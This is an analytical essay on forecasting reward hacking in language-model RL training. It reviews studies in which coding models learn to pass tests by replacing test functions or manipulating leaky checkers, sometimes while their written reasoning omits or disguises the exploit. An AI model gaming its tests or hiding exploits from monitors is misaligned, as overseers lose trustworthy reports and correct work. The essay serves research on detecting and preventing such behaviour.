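The resulting curves explained at least 91% of the variation in the training reward of three models. But they describe a policy only by its average reward, so they can't distinguish a policy that passes 70% of the tests honestly from one that passes 70% by cheating. They can therefore help predict when the proxy reward will rise, but not when exploitation will begin. Ghosh and colleagues propose checking for reward hacking separately, by watching for a gap between the reward in training and the reward in evaluation.

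A pilot run can be uninformative if its learning rate is too low. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that pass their input through the same layers several times, reports four runs of 94 to 421 steps with a learning rate of 0.000001. Their KL distance reached only about 0.0002, whereas in a successful run on school mathematics it grew from 0.013 to 0.084. A developer who saw no exploitation in the 421-step run would have learned almost nothing about later training, because the model had hardly changed.

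The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects the conversion. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the usual choice, with a newer optimizer, Muon. They used GRPO to train models with between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics for 272 steps. At the same learning rate, AdamW moved the model further in KL distance, and Muon performed best at learning rates two to four times as high. AdamW's individual updates were only about 10% to 40% larger, which does not fully explain the difference. A developer also can't use the total change in the parameters as a common scale, because AdamW concentrated its changes in a few directions while Muon spread them over hundreds.

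The KL penalty in a recipe may not do what its setting suggests either. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examined a common but incorrect shortcut for computing the penalty's effect on the parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this shortcut had no effective KL constraint, however large the penalty was. With a correct estimate, a stronger penalty let the model reach the same training reward at a lower KL distance. Other developers omit the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent works that report better performance without one.

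A developer should therefore measure how KL distance grows under the full run's settings instead of calculating it from those settings. The measurements must also use the same definition as the formulas of Gao and colleagues, which use the KL distance for whole answers. A KL distance averaged over tokens, the word pieces that a model writes, can be hundreds of times smaller.

### When the formula stops applying

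Both formulas describe averages over the answers a model usually gives, but optimization can shift probability toward answers it almost never gives. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens if some of those rare answers have very large reward errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

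They treat the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They proved that in this case a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL distance arbitrarily close to zero while its gold reward is no better than the starting model's.

An example with a simple distribution shows how. Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³, and that the highest rewards are due to error. The starting model then gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A new policy gives such answers once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its average proxy reward by about 1 or more, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The KL distance is approximately

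0.001 · ln(0.001 / 0.000000001) − 0.001 ≈ 0.013 nats

If a policy gives answers with rewards above a million once in a million attempts, its average reward can rise by one at a KL distance of about 0.00003 nats. When rewards are normally distributed, even a gain of one standard deviation requires a KL distance of at least half a nat. The familiar growth of reward with the square root of KL distance therefore depends on extreme rewards being rare enough.

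A pilot is very unlikely to reveal such a tail. Even five million rollouts from the starting model, about as many as DeepSeek's full run used, would have only a 0.5% chance of including one of the one-in-a-billion answers. The early measurements could closely follow a smooth curve and still contain no information about the answers that will later matter most.

Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep increasing both reward and KL distance than to find these policies. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal. Because random sampling is a poor way to find extreme values, they also searched directly for text that the larger reward model scored highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add more than 13 nats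 of KL distance and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those reward models, although they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. A pass-or-fail reward has no heavy tail because it cannot exceed 1.

The gold reward can still peak and then fall when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, the gold reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent in practice, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. A developer who has checked the tails still does not know how strongly error and quality will be connected later in the run.

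*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason why an early trend can change direction. It studies environments with a finite number of states and actions, where a policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. In an idealized version of training, the policy moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, until it hits a face and has to turn.

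Between turns, the gold reward changes at a constant rate per unit of distance, so it can rise steadily until the policy hits a face and fall steadily afterward. A pilot run that ended before the turn would show only a straight line, and a curve fitted to that line could place the peak correctly only by luck. The curves of Gao and colleagues bent well before their peaks, so this picture does not describe their runs exactly, but the geometry does not guarantee an early bend in other experiments.

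### A stopping rule instead of a forecast

Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry to decide when to stop without knowing the gold reward. The developer must supply an angle θ that limits how far the gold reward's direction can differ from the proxy's. An angle of zero means that the two rank all policies identically. At each update, the developer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved, and stops when the result falls below

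sin θ × (the greatest possible gain per unit of distance)

Suppose an update moves at an angle φ to the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. Its gain per unit of distance is then cos φ times the greatest possible gain. In the worst case, the update is at an angle of φ + θ to the gold reward's direction. It cannot reduce the gold reward as long as this angle is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently cos φ is at least sin θ. The developer therefore stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its greatest possible rate if θ is 30 degrees, or less than about 17% of that rate if θ is 10 degrees.

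The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. The gold reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule stops training at the first point where any gold reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

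The guarantee holds only if θ is large enough. If the developer underestimates θ, the gold reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive measure of the gold reward, such as expert judgment. But experts who judged only ordinary answers could miss the rare ones on which the two rewards disagree. The rule also requires the frequency of each action in every state. For a language model, every possible unfinished text is a separate state, so a developer could only approximate these frequencies from rollouts, which the researchers acknowledge may be expensive and noisy.

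Even with perfect inputs, the rule does not predict when training will need to stop. It is used to decide whether to make the next update, so if a pilot run never triggers it, the developer learns only that stopping was not yet necessary.

### Pilots with no exploits

Many pilots end without a detected exploit, but that result still sets an upper limit on how common exploits were. If the true exploit rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A developer who finds no exploits in 3,000 rollouts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 0.1%.

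If the full run has 100 times as many rollouts as the pilot, an exploit rate of 3/n, where n is the number of pilot rollouts, would produce about 300 exploits even if training never reinforced the behavior. Reinforcement can make the number much larger.

The limit also assumes that the detector catches every exploit and that the rollouts are independent. If the detector catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Rollouts on the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. For example, a pilot might have 3,200 rollouts, 16 on each of 200 tasks, with a loophole in only some of the tasks. Even if the model exploited the loophole wherever it existed, a clean pilot would show only that fewer than about 1.5% of tasks contain it, because the relevant n is 200.

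The same reasoning applies to whole runs. The hazard is the chance that onset occurs at a given step in a run that has not had it yet. Ten pilots of 100 steps without onset provide 1,000 steps of observation, so the upper limit on a constant hazard is about 3/1,000, or 0.003 per step. A run that has reached step 100 without onset would then have this chance of onset by step 500:

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

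For a new run starting at step 0, the chance of onset would be about 78%. The true hazard might also be zero, so the ten pilots are consistent with anything from no risk to a probable onset.

Lowering the 70% to 10% would take about 114 clean pilots, which would use as many steps as nearly 23 full runs of 500 steps. A developer worried about a late onset learns more from a few long runs than from many short ones.

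All this assumes that the hazard stays constant, which is optimistic if it rises during training. The repeated runs of Deng and colleagues suggest that it does. With a constant hazard, onsets would be so scattered that the medians of two sets of five runs would differ by more than 60% on average, but they found a difference of 24%. However, they counted censored runs as having onset at the last step, which may also have brought the medians closer together.

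Clean pilots can be very misleading when the hazard rises during training. If onsets cluster within about 40 steps of step 300, almost every 500-step run will reach onset even though almost every 100-step pilot is clean. Running more 100-step pilots would not reveal the later onsets.

Suppose that in five runs of 300 steps, three have onset at steps 180, 220 and 260, and the other two end without onset. Leaving out the two censored runs gives an average onset of step 220. Counting each of them as 300, as Deng and colleagues do, gives step 252. Both averages are too early, because the censored runs would have reached onset after step 300 or not at all.

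A better method counts a run with onset by the probability of onset at that step, and a censored run by the probability of reaching its last step without onset. With a constant hazard, the best estimate is 3 onsets divided by 1,260 total steps observed, or an average wait of 420 steps. If the hazard rises, the average will be lower, but the method still counts the censored runs correctly. Deng and colleagues report medians, which are less sensitive than averages. The median in this example is 260 wherever the two late onsets fall.

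### How defenders of curve fitting can reply

A large error in the location of the peak may cost little gold reward, because the curve is fairly flat near its top. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a run that stops at k times the peak value of d keeps this share of the greatest possible gain:

k(1 − ln k)

A developer who estimates a/b as 3.3 when it is 3 will stop at 1.35 times the right value of d. The KL distance will be 82% too large, but the model will keep about 94% of the peak gain. In the earlier example, a developer who stopped at curve A's peak when curve B was correct would keep 92%, and one who went on to curve B's peak when curve A was correct would keep 85%. Estimates this inaccurate are still good enough for choosing a stopping point if the decline is gradual. They are less useful for keeping the hack rate under a fixed threshold, since a run can cross that threshold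 while the gold reward is still near its maximum.

Defenders can also report a range instead of a single peak. The range would have to cover the peaks predicted by every formula that fits the pilot, which in the example is step 250 to step 1,220. That is too wide for planning the length of the full run, but it gives the developer a reason to start measuring the gold reward closely from about step 250.

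Running several pilots helps to separate a trend from the luck of one run, but it does not protect against a mistake in the formula or an exploit that none of them has found. The pilots are most useful if they stop at different points. Some could use a higher learning rate, so that they cover more KL distance and pass the peak sooner. This works only if the gold reward depends on KL distance in the same way at both learning rates, and the evidence for that is indirect. In Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models, a measure of how much the models forgot from earlier training followed KL distance similarly for both optimizers across a range of learning rates. The relationship was less clear in the larger models, and the researchers did not measure overoptimization.

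The strongest reply is that a developer can keep refitting the curve during the full run. At step 200, curves A and B were indistinguishable with 1,000 answers per measurement. By step 300 they differ by about 0.10, or three standard errors, and by step 400 they differ by 0.20. The quadratic alternative would have fallen to about 1.06 by step 400, less than half the value of either A or B. The developer could then rule out two of the three curves more than 300 steps before either A or B would peak.

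Refitting gives up part of the original aim, because the developer has to start the expensive run before getting a useful forecast. It also requires frequent gold measurements. In many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs, a developer who checked only after each quarter of the data would have learned of the peak too late. Refitting works only if the gold reward curve bends early enough for the developer to act. If an exploit spreads from a few rollouts to most of them between two measurements, every earlier fit will have used only data from before the change.

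## The case that exploits arrive without warning in the training curves

Skeptics of curve fitting point to runs in which exploits took over with no early bend in the curve. They often claim that the overall reward curve contains no sign of a coming exploit, and that nothing else a developer could measure does either. The recorded runs support only the first claim.

### Sudden failures in simulated environments

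Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early version of the argument in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using small neural networks that controlled simulated systems. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: highway traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained networks of many sizes on these proxies, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and then measured the gold reward.

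| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did larger networks get less gold reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
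| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Atari | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the task that rewards average speed, a self-driving car has to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller networks merge the car, which slows the others slightly. Larger networks stop it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never have to brake. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average commute time, because the stopped car's passengers are stuck. The change happens at a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumps and the gold reward drops. A curve fitted to the smaller networks would have predicted that a somewhat larger one would also merge the car.

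These jumps occur between networks of different sizes, each with its own training run, not between steps of a single run. They are a reason to distrust a small model as a pilot for a large one, but they have little bearing on a short pilot run of the full-sized model.

Pan and colleagues varied training time in only one check, using the Atari proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. The gold reward rose with the proxy and then fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' language models, and Pan and colleagues don't describe the fall as sudden. In two other checks, they gave the traffic controller finer control over acceleration and tested more of the city's population for COVID-19. Both times the proxy reward stayed about the same while the gold reward fell, so a curve fitted to the proxy could not have shown the decline.

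They also calculated the correlation between proxy and gold reward over 30 rollouts at a checkpoint less than 1% of the way through training, which a very short pilot could reach. The correlation was positive in three of the four cases they examined, but networks still went on to exploit some of the positively correlated proxies. The correlation was somewhat informative, since the proxies most closely correlated with the gold reward caused no exploitation and the one with a negative correlation caused the most.

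Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough, and proposed detecting anomalies as well. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has 74 trained networks, 38 of which one of the researchers had labeled problematic. A detector compares each network with a small trusted one by measuring how differently the two would act in the same situations. Its score is the probability that it rates a random problematic network as more anomalous than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector averaged the differences over time and scored 89% on one traffic task but 45% on the COVID-19 task. Another used the range of the differences and scored 88% on the COVID-19 task but 57% on a different traffic task, so a developer facing a new task would not know which to trust.

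Such a detector works only on a network that already exists. Running it on every checkpoint could shorten the time between onset and discovery, but it would not predict onset. Pan and colleagues also called for better ways to examine networks internally, to find new behaviors before they dominate. They evidently thought something measurable might change beforehand.

### Coding models that learn to fool their tests

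MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the question in large language models. They gave a model knowledge of several ways to make a testing program report success for wrong code, either through its instructions or through earlier training on synthetic documents that mentioned the exploits. They then trained it on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where those methods worked. Skeptics cite how quickly the exploits then spread, but the researchers had arranged the training to produce a model that exploits its rewards, so that they could study how it behaved elsewhere. Outsiders also can't check whether the speed depended on Anthropic's training system or model weights, because both are private.

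In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. In one version, they described the exploits in the instructions and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to exploit the tests under most of the three KL penalties the researchers tried.

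The hack rate did not always rise smoothly. One run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to exploit the tests and then stopped. In several long runs, the model learned the exploits, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned them again more robustly. A developer who fitted a trend to the collapse would have concluded that the problem was going away. Golechha and colleagues cannot explain this pattern and suspect it may be a quirk of training.

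They also had to adjust the training setup to get exploitation. They selected harder programming problems, of which a strong model could solve only about 5%. For the models that had learned about the exploits from documents, they changed settings to encourage exploration and increased the number of rollouts per task. Their runs show that exploitation can develop this way, but not how often it does in runs that nobody has tuned to produce it.

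In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models for 500 steps on difficult programming problems and scored the same programs with two checkers. A leaky checker, which the model could manipulate, provided the reward. They used a strict checker, which blocked the three known exploits, only for auditing. Comparing the two scores makes it easier to see what the reward curve leaves out.

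When the instructions described the exploits, the leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. To a developer with only the leaky checker, the rise would have looked like a model learning to solve hard problems. Fitting a curve to the strict pass rate would not have helped either, because gold reward had barely risen and so had little room to fall. Exploitation could therefore spread without overoptimization. Instructions that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them.

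In the version with documents, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began using exploits later than the other models and used them less. A developer who used it as a pilot for the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family would have expected exploits to start later than they did. The two models also came to rely on different exploits, so a detector built for the pilot's exploit could have missed the main one in the full run.

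Models can also find an exploit that nobody has described to them. Some coding tasks let the model replace the function that tests its program, a loophole that Deng and colleagues also studied. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used or attempted this exploit in about 0.09% of its answers. By about step 80 to 100, exploits outnumbered correct programs in every run without a countermeasure. These tasks were also designed to be hard enough for exploits to appear within a reasonable number of steps.

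Each step had 256 rollouts, so a 40-step pilot would produce 10,240. Even if training had not yet changed the initial rate, about nine of those would use or attempt the exploit. That is far too few to visibly affect the reward curve, but a simple search for programs that define their own test function would find them.

### Similar beginnings, different outcomes

Skeptics can also point to models that look alike at the start but end up behaving very differently. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can cheat by changing the puzzle or the check. A separate program compares the answer with the original puzzle, so the gold reward is exact and easy to compute.

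When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the check, and about 1.2% of these were exploits.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Several then learned to cheat within 100 steps, and two reached rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in a final evaluation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed near zero throughout. A curve fitted to the first few hack rates would have predicted the same flat line for every model.

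The published hack-rate curves are rolling averages, which spread a sudden jump over several steps, so they are poor evidence of how abrupt the change was. They do show that some models started to cheat much later than others.

Khalifa and colleagues also report an imperfect warning sign in the reward curve. Some models turned to exploits when their gold reward had stopped improving. Because the proxy and gold rewards were almost the same before cheating began, the developer could have seen this plateau in the proxy too. But an honest model also plateaus once it has learned all it can. Other models abandoned correct solutions for exploits, so a developer could not have relied on a plateau to appear first.

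A better indicator was available before reinforcement learning began. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. For all three models, the version trained on 5% was the slowest to start cheating. For one model, all three versions reached a hack rate of about 80%, so the share of exploits affected only how soon they got there. A developer who had audited the fine-tuning data could have predicted which version would start cheating last, but not when it would start.

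EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the opposite problem. The nonprofit research group wanted to study how exploitation emerges and expected reinforcement learning to produce it. It built about 750 programming problems covering 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own vulnerable checker, with a secure checker for comparison, and every problem contained hints from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

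They mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many hyperparameters, mixtures of exploits and ways of giving feedback. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless instructed to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that gap overstated the amount of exploitation, because many apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with mistakes that inadequate tests had missed.

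These runs showed no sudden takeoff before they ended. They are censored, however, so EleutherAI could not rule out a later onset without training for longer than it could afford.

The researchers then looked for a reason by fine-tuning models on 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suggests this difference may be related to how slowly the Qwen models learned exploits in reinforcement learning.

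In the UK experiment, when the instructions did not describe the exploits, both Olmo models learned them and both GPT-OSS models did not, even though a developer might have expected the GPT-OSS models to be especially quick to exploit their rewards. A test before reinforcement learning would also have been misleading, because training on the documents had made the GPT-OSS models, but generally not the Olmo models, more likely to use exploits described in the prompt. This fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that a model with a higher initial hack rate can take longer to reach onset.

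Researchers who study exploitation usually choose tasks and settings that produce it, and they have less to publish when it doesn't appear, so published runs probably overstate how often exploits take over. They may also overstate how quickly this happens, since a fast change is easier to capture in a short run.

### What the average reward leaves out

The reward curve can fail to show exploitation even when a developer measures it perfectly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze training in which a checker either accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change, the share of correct answers changes at the rate

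(1 − q)·p′ − p·q′

The share of correct answers, p(1 − q), therefore falls whenever p·q′ is greater than (1 − q)·p′. Suppose the checker accepts 40% of answers at the start of a run, all of them correct, and 50% at the end. If 10% of the accepted answers are exploits by then, the share of correct answers has risen to 45%. If 30% are exploits, it has fallen to 35%. The average reward is p, the share of answers the checker accepts, so the reward curve is the same in both cases.

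Moya and colleagues proved a stronger result, which also covers the rest of the training record. They compared two situations with the same checker. In one, every answer the checker accepts is correct, and in the other, some of the accepted answers are exploits. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the answers, rewards, gradients and model parameters have the same probabilities in both. An alarm based on this record alone must therefore go off as often when there are no exploits as when there are some.

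Measurement can still help, because this argument assumes that the developer knows nothing about which answers are correct beyond the checker's verdicts. Someone who reads an accepted program and sees that it tampers with its tests adds the missing information. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit. They show that auditing some answers can provide enough information to reduce exploits while increasing the number of correct answers, provided that the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward.

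Noise makes the reward curve even less useful early on. If half of 256 independent rollouts pass, the pass rate at one step has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Exploits in 2% of rollouts, the threshold MacDiarmid and colleagues used, raise the pass rate by at most 2 points. Averaging over ten steps would reduce the standard error to about 1 point, but the developer would still need to know how much the model would have improved without exploits.

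Other parts of the reward can hide the change too. In the UK replication, a rollout earned 1 point for formatting its reasoning correctly and 4 points for passing the tests. If the share of correctly formatted rollouts rises from 50% to 100%, the average reward goes up by 0.5. It also goes up by 0.5 if one rollout in eight begins to pass the tests by using an exploit when it would otherwise have failed.

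A developer can see much more by examining individual rollouts. At a hack rate of 2%, a step with 256 rollouts contains about five exploits. Running a strict checker alongside the leaky one, as Hu and colleagues did, can reveal these exploits and separate them from changes in task difficulty, because both checkers grade the same programs. But the strict checker must be good enough to catch the exploits. In that experiment, some of the Qwen models' programs passed it because they contained the expected answers to the test cases.

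The model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. In the version with documents, the two Qwen models' reasoning left out the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of exploits. For Gemma and Llama, the figure was nearly 100%. Golechha and colleagues counted mentions of exploitation in their models' reasoning, and in some runs the count rose along with the hack rate. But in the runs that combined the documents with descriptions in the instructions, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model exploited the tests without mentioning it, so a developer who relied on such mentions would have had no warning.

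Extra sampling can also reveal exploits while they are still much too rare to affect an average. In a later experiment, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B directly on examples of exploits and tested saved copies of the model on other kinds. The first copy produced two exploits in about 10,000 answers, and the last copy had an exploit rate of 61%. The researchers chose this kind of training over reinforcement learning partly because its learning curve was more predictable, so the rise is not evidence that exploits would increase in a similar way under reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues found other early signs in a reinforcement learning run, where what the model could recognize and explain changed about 60 to more than 100 steps before exploits became frequent.

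A developer who finds two exploits in 10,000 answers cannot predict from that rate alone when exploits will become common. It could take 50 more steps or 5,000, depending on how quickly training reinforces them.

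## Whether the suddenness is real: how a rare exploit grows

An exploit that appears twice in 10,000 rollouts may later become common because the model suddenly learns something new, or because training makes it slightly more likely at every step. A developer can hope to extrapolate only in the second case. In both cases, the hack rate can stay near zero for most of the run and then climb quickly.

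### Steady growth that looks like a jump

Steady growth is easier to see in log-odds. If an exploit has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of one in a million corresponds to log-odds of −13.8, 1% to −4.6 and 50% to zero. Suppose training raises the log-odds by the same amount s at every step. The exploit then reaches 50% after about

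ln(1/p) / s

steps. An exploit that starts ten times rarer arrives only 2.3/s steps later, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, and each step uses 256 rollouts.

| Step | Hack rate | Exploits expected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 60 | 0.04% | 1 |
| 80 | 0.3% | 7 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 53 |
| 120 | 14% | 370 |
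| 138 | 50% | 1,700 |

A developer who stopped at step 60 would have about one exploit in 15,360 rollouts, and a 38% chance of having none. Fewer than 80 steps later, half of all rollouts would exploit the reward, even though each step multiplied the odds of an exploit by the same factor, about 1.105.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a related argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains that they attributed many of these jumps to how researchers scored the models. A score can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its words are right. If the chance of getting each word right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

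This only partly applies to exploits. A developer who records just the step at which the hack rate passes 50% turns gradual growth into a single event. But the hack rate itself is a plain average, so it doesn't distort the exploit's probability. It is also the quantity that matters in practice, since a model that exploits its reward on half its tasks is a serious problem even if its log-odds rose smoothly.

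Some changes also stay abrupt under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on multiple-choice exams. Accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers improved only after the models' general prediction error fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes runs that differed only in their random seed but still split into two distinct groups on smoother measures. These studies concern learning from text, so they don't settle whether an exploit's log-odds rise steadily in reinforcement learning.

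### Three growth laws

The simplest training rule, policy gradient, changes the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Suppose a model has only two behaviours, exploiting and not exploiting, with one adjustable score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the log-odds of exploiting equal the exploit's score minus the other score.

If exploiting earns g more reward than not exploiting, the average reward is g·p plus a constant. Raising the exploit's score by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and lowering the other score by the same amount has the same effect. With a learning rate of η, each step therefore moves both scores by ηg·p(1 − p) in opposite directions, so the log-odds rise by

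2ηg · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is small for a rare exploit because the model learns from what it samples and seldom samples the exploit. While p is small, 1/p falls by the same amount at every step under this equation, so the time to onset is proportional to 1/p. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this form to forecast how behaviours change in training.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards within a group differ mainly because of exploits, this standard deviation is about g·√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it cancels g, so the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The time to onset is then proportional to 1/√p.

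The table compares the three laws. The constants s, c and k depend on the recipe. The example at the bottom starts at a hack rate of 0.01% and uses constants that put onset at step 1,000 under each law.

| | Constant-rate law | Square-root law | Proportional law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in log-odds per step | s | c·√(p(1 − p)) | k·p(1 − p) |
| Approximate steps to onset | ln(1/p)/s | 2/(c√p) | 1/(kp) |
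| Effect of starting ten times rarer | 2.3/s more steps | 3.2 times as long | 10 times as long |
| Example: hack rate reaches 0.1% | Step 250 | Step 684 | Step 899 |
| Example: hack rate reaches 1% | Step 501 | Step 901 | Step 989 |
| Example: hack rate reaches 10% | Step 761 | Step 973 | Step 999 |
| Example: hack rate reaches 50% | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000 |

A developer who notices the exploit at 1% has about 500 steps to react under the constant-rate law, but 11 under the proportional law. The proportional law is as smooth as the others, but its log-odds also stay nearly flat and then rise sharply. An exploit that follows a smooth equation may therefore still not give a useful warning.

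The laws also predict different onset times when a developer has measured both the hack rate and its current growth. Suppose the hack rate is 0.04% and the log-odds are rising by 0.1 per step. The constant-rate law puts onset about 78 steps away, the square-root law about 20 and the proportional law about 10. To choose between them, the developer must find out whether the growth rate is rising.

Estimating the growth rate takes a lot of sampling. In the one-in-a-million example, a developer could sample copies of the model saved at steps 40 and 60. Finding about ten exploits in each would take about 208,000 rollouts in total, more than 13 times as many as the pilot used, and would give a rate of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.02. Checking whether the rate had changed would require a third copy, and finding ten exploits in one saved at step 20 would take another 1.35 million rollouts.

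### Which law should a developer expect?

According to the derivations, the square-root law holds only when groups are large enough to contain several exploits each. When the hack rate p is far below 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts in a group, most groups contain no exploit and do nothing to reinforce it. A group with a single exploit gives it the same advantage however rare the exploit is overall, so the average push toward the exploit is proportional to the number of such groups, and therefore to p. With groups of 16, growth is closer to the proportional law until the hack rate reaches several percent.

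The constant-rate law holds exactly for the idealized optimizer of Choi and colleagues, which multiplies every answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. It could also hold roughly in real training if reinforcing common answers makes the exploit more likely as a side effect. AdamW divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can move a parameter nearly as far as a large one. This could bring growth closer to a constant rate when the exploit supplies most of the gradient.

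All three laws compare exploits that differ only in their starting probability, so they don't conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that one model can start with a higher hack rate than another and still reach onset later.

### A test with planted words

Prime Intellect's planted-word experiment allows a rough test, because the researchers repeated it with words of very different rarity. For each word, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for 100 steps on the prompt about an ancient forest, with a batch size of 128. The table leaves out "whisper", which began above 50%. I set each law's constant to match the result for "midnight", so only the other four rows test the laws.

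| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% | Constant-rate prediction | Square-root prediction | Proportional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 | 60 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 40 | 90 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 28 | 57 | 180 |

The simple rules give these predictions. Solving the equations exactly changes the last row only slightly, to 28, 58 and 165.

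None of the laws fits every word. The constant-rate law predicts onset well for "forgotten" but far too early for the three rarest words. The log-odds rose by an average of about 0.23 per step for "forgotten" and "midnight", about half that for "ocean" and "copper", and about 0.06 for "Tuesday". Growth was slower for rarer words, as the other two laws predict, but the square-root law predicts onset too early for "Tuesday" and the proportional law predicts it too late for "copper".

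Prime Intellect describes the relationship above 1% as log-linear, with each doubling of the starting share reducing the number of steps by about three to five. Very few points support this description, since only "forgotten" and "midnight" fall between 1% and 50%.

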